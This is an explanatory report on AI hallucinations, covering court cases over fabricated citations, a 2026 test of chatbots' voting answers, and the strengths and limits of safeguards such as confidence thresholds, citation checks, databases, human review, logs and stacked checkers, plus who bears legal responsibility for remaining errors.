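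Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It had 712 entries at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them decisions from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

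The list can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Not every entry involves a punishment, either. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, and a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but these figures include both penalties and other parties' legal fees.

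Some courts have gone further than fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations without checking them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

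### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Researchers asked the tools common questions about 63 close races, drawn from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to the nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

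The errors were concentrated in a few products. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on Claude's dates could have lost the chance to vote, although checking the deadline on an official website would have taken a minute.

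NPR published the results with the companies' replies on 2 November (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI said a separate experiment, in which NPR had pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. SpaceX, the maker of Grok, did not respond, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the replies (*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

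The nonprofit's comparison weakens Anthropic's explanation, but the comparison was internal. In September, Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that an earlier study had found nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude incomplete or outdated. That figure is higher partly because it also counts incomplete answers, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots improved between September and October.

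### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

A system can pass a question to a person when the model is not confident enough. If the person costs H per question and the model has a probability c of being right, the model should answer only if (1 − c) × L is less than H, or

c > 1 − H/L

For the refund requests, H = $15 and L = $500, so the threshold is 97%. Abstaining when two answers disagree, as Kalai and colleagues tried, is simpler because it needs no estimate of c.

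A threshold works only if the model's confidence is reliable. Even this threshold would let through an error that the model gives a 99% probability, like some of those Huang and colleagues found.

Unanswered questions are also a problem, and they may mainly affect certain users. In the voting test, 32% of the responses to Spanish questions were refusals, error messages or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that counted only false answers would miss this difference.

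### Retrieving sources and checking the citations

A model that retrieves documents can cite them, so the reader knows where to check the answer. But even specialised legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools they tested are now old, so current rates may well be lower.

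A more thorough citation check catches more errors but takes more effort. A program can very easily look up whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project that compare AI's legal work with court records. Finding a quotation in the text of a decision is nearly as easy. Judging whether the decision supports the argument, or whether the argument helps the client, takes far more effort.

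The easy checks may therefore leave the more serious errors in place, much as web search in HalluHard prevented false references better than it prevented unsupported claims.

### Databases, software tests and proof checkers

A check is more independent if it uses something other than a language model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would use a verified database from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, for questions about voting (The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026)). Such a lookup can correct an error that the model repeats every time. It fails if the database is out of date, the software doesn't detect that a question needs it, or the customer uses the model through a product that isn't connected to the database.

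Even a rarely used connection may be worth building. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting. The average error rate across all conversations would barely change even if every one of those answers were wrong.

Software tests run a program and compare its output with the expected result. They are easy to repeat, but they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. The usual tests of AI-written kernels, for example, don't check for batch invariance.

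Proof checkers are stricter because they verify every step of a formal proof, so a fluent but invalid argument will not pass. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the user intended. For example, the proof behind Vosti covers whether outputs repeat exactly, not whether the answers are true.

### Human review

People can judge things that no program checks reliably, such as whether a summary is misleading. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues call expert review one of the most reliable ways to catch hallucinations, but warn that experts get tired and may trust a machine too much. They cite a study in which people followed a robot's directions in an emergency just after watching it perform badly. They also left a reference invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their own article, with a label without which few readers would notice that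 it was invented.

Review gets harder as models improve. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer sees 49 correct answers for every wrong one. If an automatic check first removes nine in ten errors, the ratio becomes about 500 to one, and reviewers can easily stop reading closely. A company can test its reviewers by adding known errors to the answers they check and counting how many they find.

Training and policies don't guarantee careful review either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in one of his filings did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so a check that only looked them up would have found nothing wrong. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

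There seem to be no good recent figures for the share of hallucinations that professional reviewers catch. The court cases show that review sometimes fails, but not how often, because a database of failures leaves out the errors lawyers caught before filing.

### Logs

A log helps people trace an error after they find it, though it doesn't prevent the error. Without a log, they may never learn the cause. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith* on a brief with two fictitious citations. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer could not explain where the citations came from and denied using generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine their origin either, but a tracker of AI incidents still listed the case.

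This uncertainty is common. Charlotin's database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers (79%).

A useful log contains the complete request and response, the settings, and the model version, although an exact replay also requires deterministic serving. Logs may also contain confidential information, which the company then has to protect.

### Why a second check may add little

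Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. A checker that catches 90% of those errors leaves 20, a rate of 0.2%. A second checker that catches 90% of the remaining errors leaves two.

This calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Now suppose that half of the errors are persistent ones that the checker shares, perhaps because it is a language model trained on similar text. It catches 90 of the 100 varying errors and none of the persistent ones, so 110 remain, a rate of 1.1%. In general, if s is the share of errors that the checkers can never catch, n checks of the same kind leave an error rate of

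e × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)^n)

| | Errors left if none are shared | Errors left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 200 |
| One check | 20 | 110 |
| Two checks | 2 | 101 |
| Three checks | 0.2 | 100.1 |

With shared errors, the second check removes nine errors and the third removes fewer than one. A database lookup that caught 90% of both kinds of error would be much more useful as the second check, because it would reduce the 110 errors to 11.

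The same assumption affects the decision to use the model. A checker that looks 90% effective when tested on errors that vary between samples catches only 45% of the errors in this example. For the refund requests, this raises the cost of a checked answer from $3 to $7.50. That is still cheaper than the alternatives, but in a task with costlier errors the difference could make the model a bad choice. Developers should therefore test a checker on errors that the model repeats as well as on those that vary. Agreement checks would do especially badly on the repeated errors.

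### Can developers catalogue the failures in one field?

All these safeguards work best against kinds of error that developers already know about. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that this limitation matters less than it seems. They accept that no finite set of safeguards can cover every possible use of a model, because new uses can always produce new kinds of failure. But a deployed system usually has a narrower job, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction. They define such a job by its inputs, document formats, users, sources, rules, standard of success, task length and time period, and argue that it produces only a few kinds of failure, which often recur.

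The evidence comes from existing classifications of errors. One study of 83 models on 35 datasets sorted the failures into 17 categories, and the most common categories contained most of the failures. On a set of programming problems, two types of error message accounted for 86% of failures. A single safeguard can also deal with several categories. For example, running calculations in Python can prevent errors in arithmetic, counting and dates.

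Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known kinds of failure, C, grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, T, until it reaches a ceiling:

C ≤ A + σ ln T

where A and σ are constants for the field. With their cautious value of 1.85 for σ, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more would take about 220 times as many, if the real number of kinds stays close to the limit. Developers would find the common kinds quickly, while the rare ones would be very expensive to find. The researchers estimate that safeguards against the five commonest of 17 kinds would cover about 57% of serious errors, and ten would cover about 81%.

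The argument depends heavily on what counts as a kind of error. One of the two error messages in the programming study, AssertionError, means that the program ran but failed a test. Any mistake in the program's logic can cause it, so a developer who knows it is common still has little idea what to fix. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose the categories, which may not match the underlying causes.

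Arbuzov and colleagues also present the logarithmic growth and the ceiling as assumptions. The number of distinct words in a large text grows faster than that, roughly with the square root of the text's length. If kinds of failure grew the same way, 100 times as many observed failures would expand a catalogue of 17 kinds to 170, compared with about 26 under the logarithmic rule. Researchers would have to count new kinds as failures accumulate in one stable field to find out which rule is closer, and Arbuzov and colleagues say this test is missing.

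A developer can run a rough version of the test by applying the Good-Turing estimate to a log of failures. If 10 of 500 logged failures are the only ones of their kind, the next failure has about a 2% chance of being a new kind. If 100 of the 500 are, the chance is about 20%, and the catalogue of failures is far from complete.

Either estimate holds only while the field stays the same. A new model version, a change in the law or a new group of users can bring new failures. The catalogue may also need more detail as safeguards improve. For example, once lawyers routinely check that cases exist, false descriptions of real cases make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

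The two claims are therefore compatible, and the bounded-field approach is a sensible way to choose safeguards. It gives less assurance of reliability, because the rare kinds of error it leaves until last may be the most harmful. Knowing the common kinds is also not enough to prevent them. In voting logistics, a narrow field where outdated dates are an obvious risk, one in seven answers was still wrong or outdated.

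### Who is responsible for the remaining errors?

Under Rule 11 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and a 2024 opinion of the American Bar Association, the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool sold for legal work, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal technology company provides the software.

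The Nebraska court took the same view in *State v. Smith*. It told lawyers that they must verify citations whether or not they use AI, removed the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't need to know whether a model had caused the errors. UNC Law Library notes that one US state also changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate.

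Responsibility can extend beyond the person who wrote the text. The American Bar Association's opinion requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on using generative AI. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and fined two of them $3,000. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, accepted responsibility for its errors and was not fined (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In the case Brinsa describes, the court punished the lawyer but not the firm.

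Honesty after an error is discovered can reduce the penalty. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A complete log makes it easier to explain the error.

These rules hold lawyers responsible for errors in answers they could have checked, which gives them a good reason to check. The rules don't cover a developer's duties to people who use its chatbot directly. If a voter misses a registration deadline because of a false answer, no lawyer has signed that answer, and the rules on court filings give the voter no claim against the company that supplied it.
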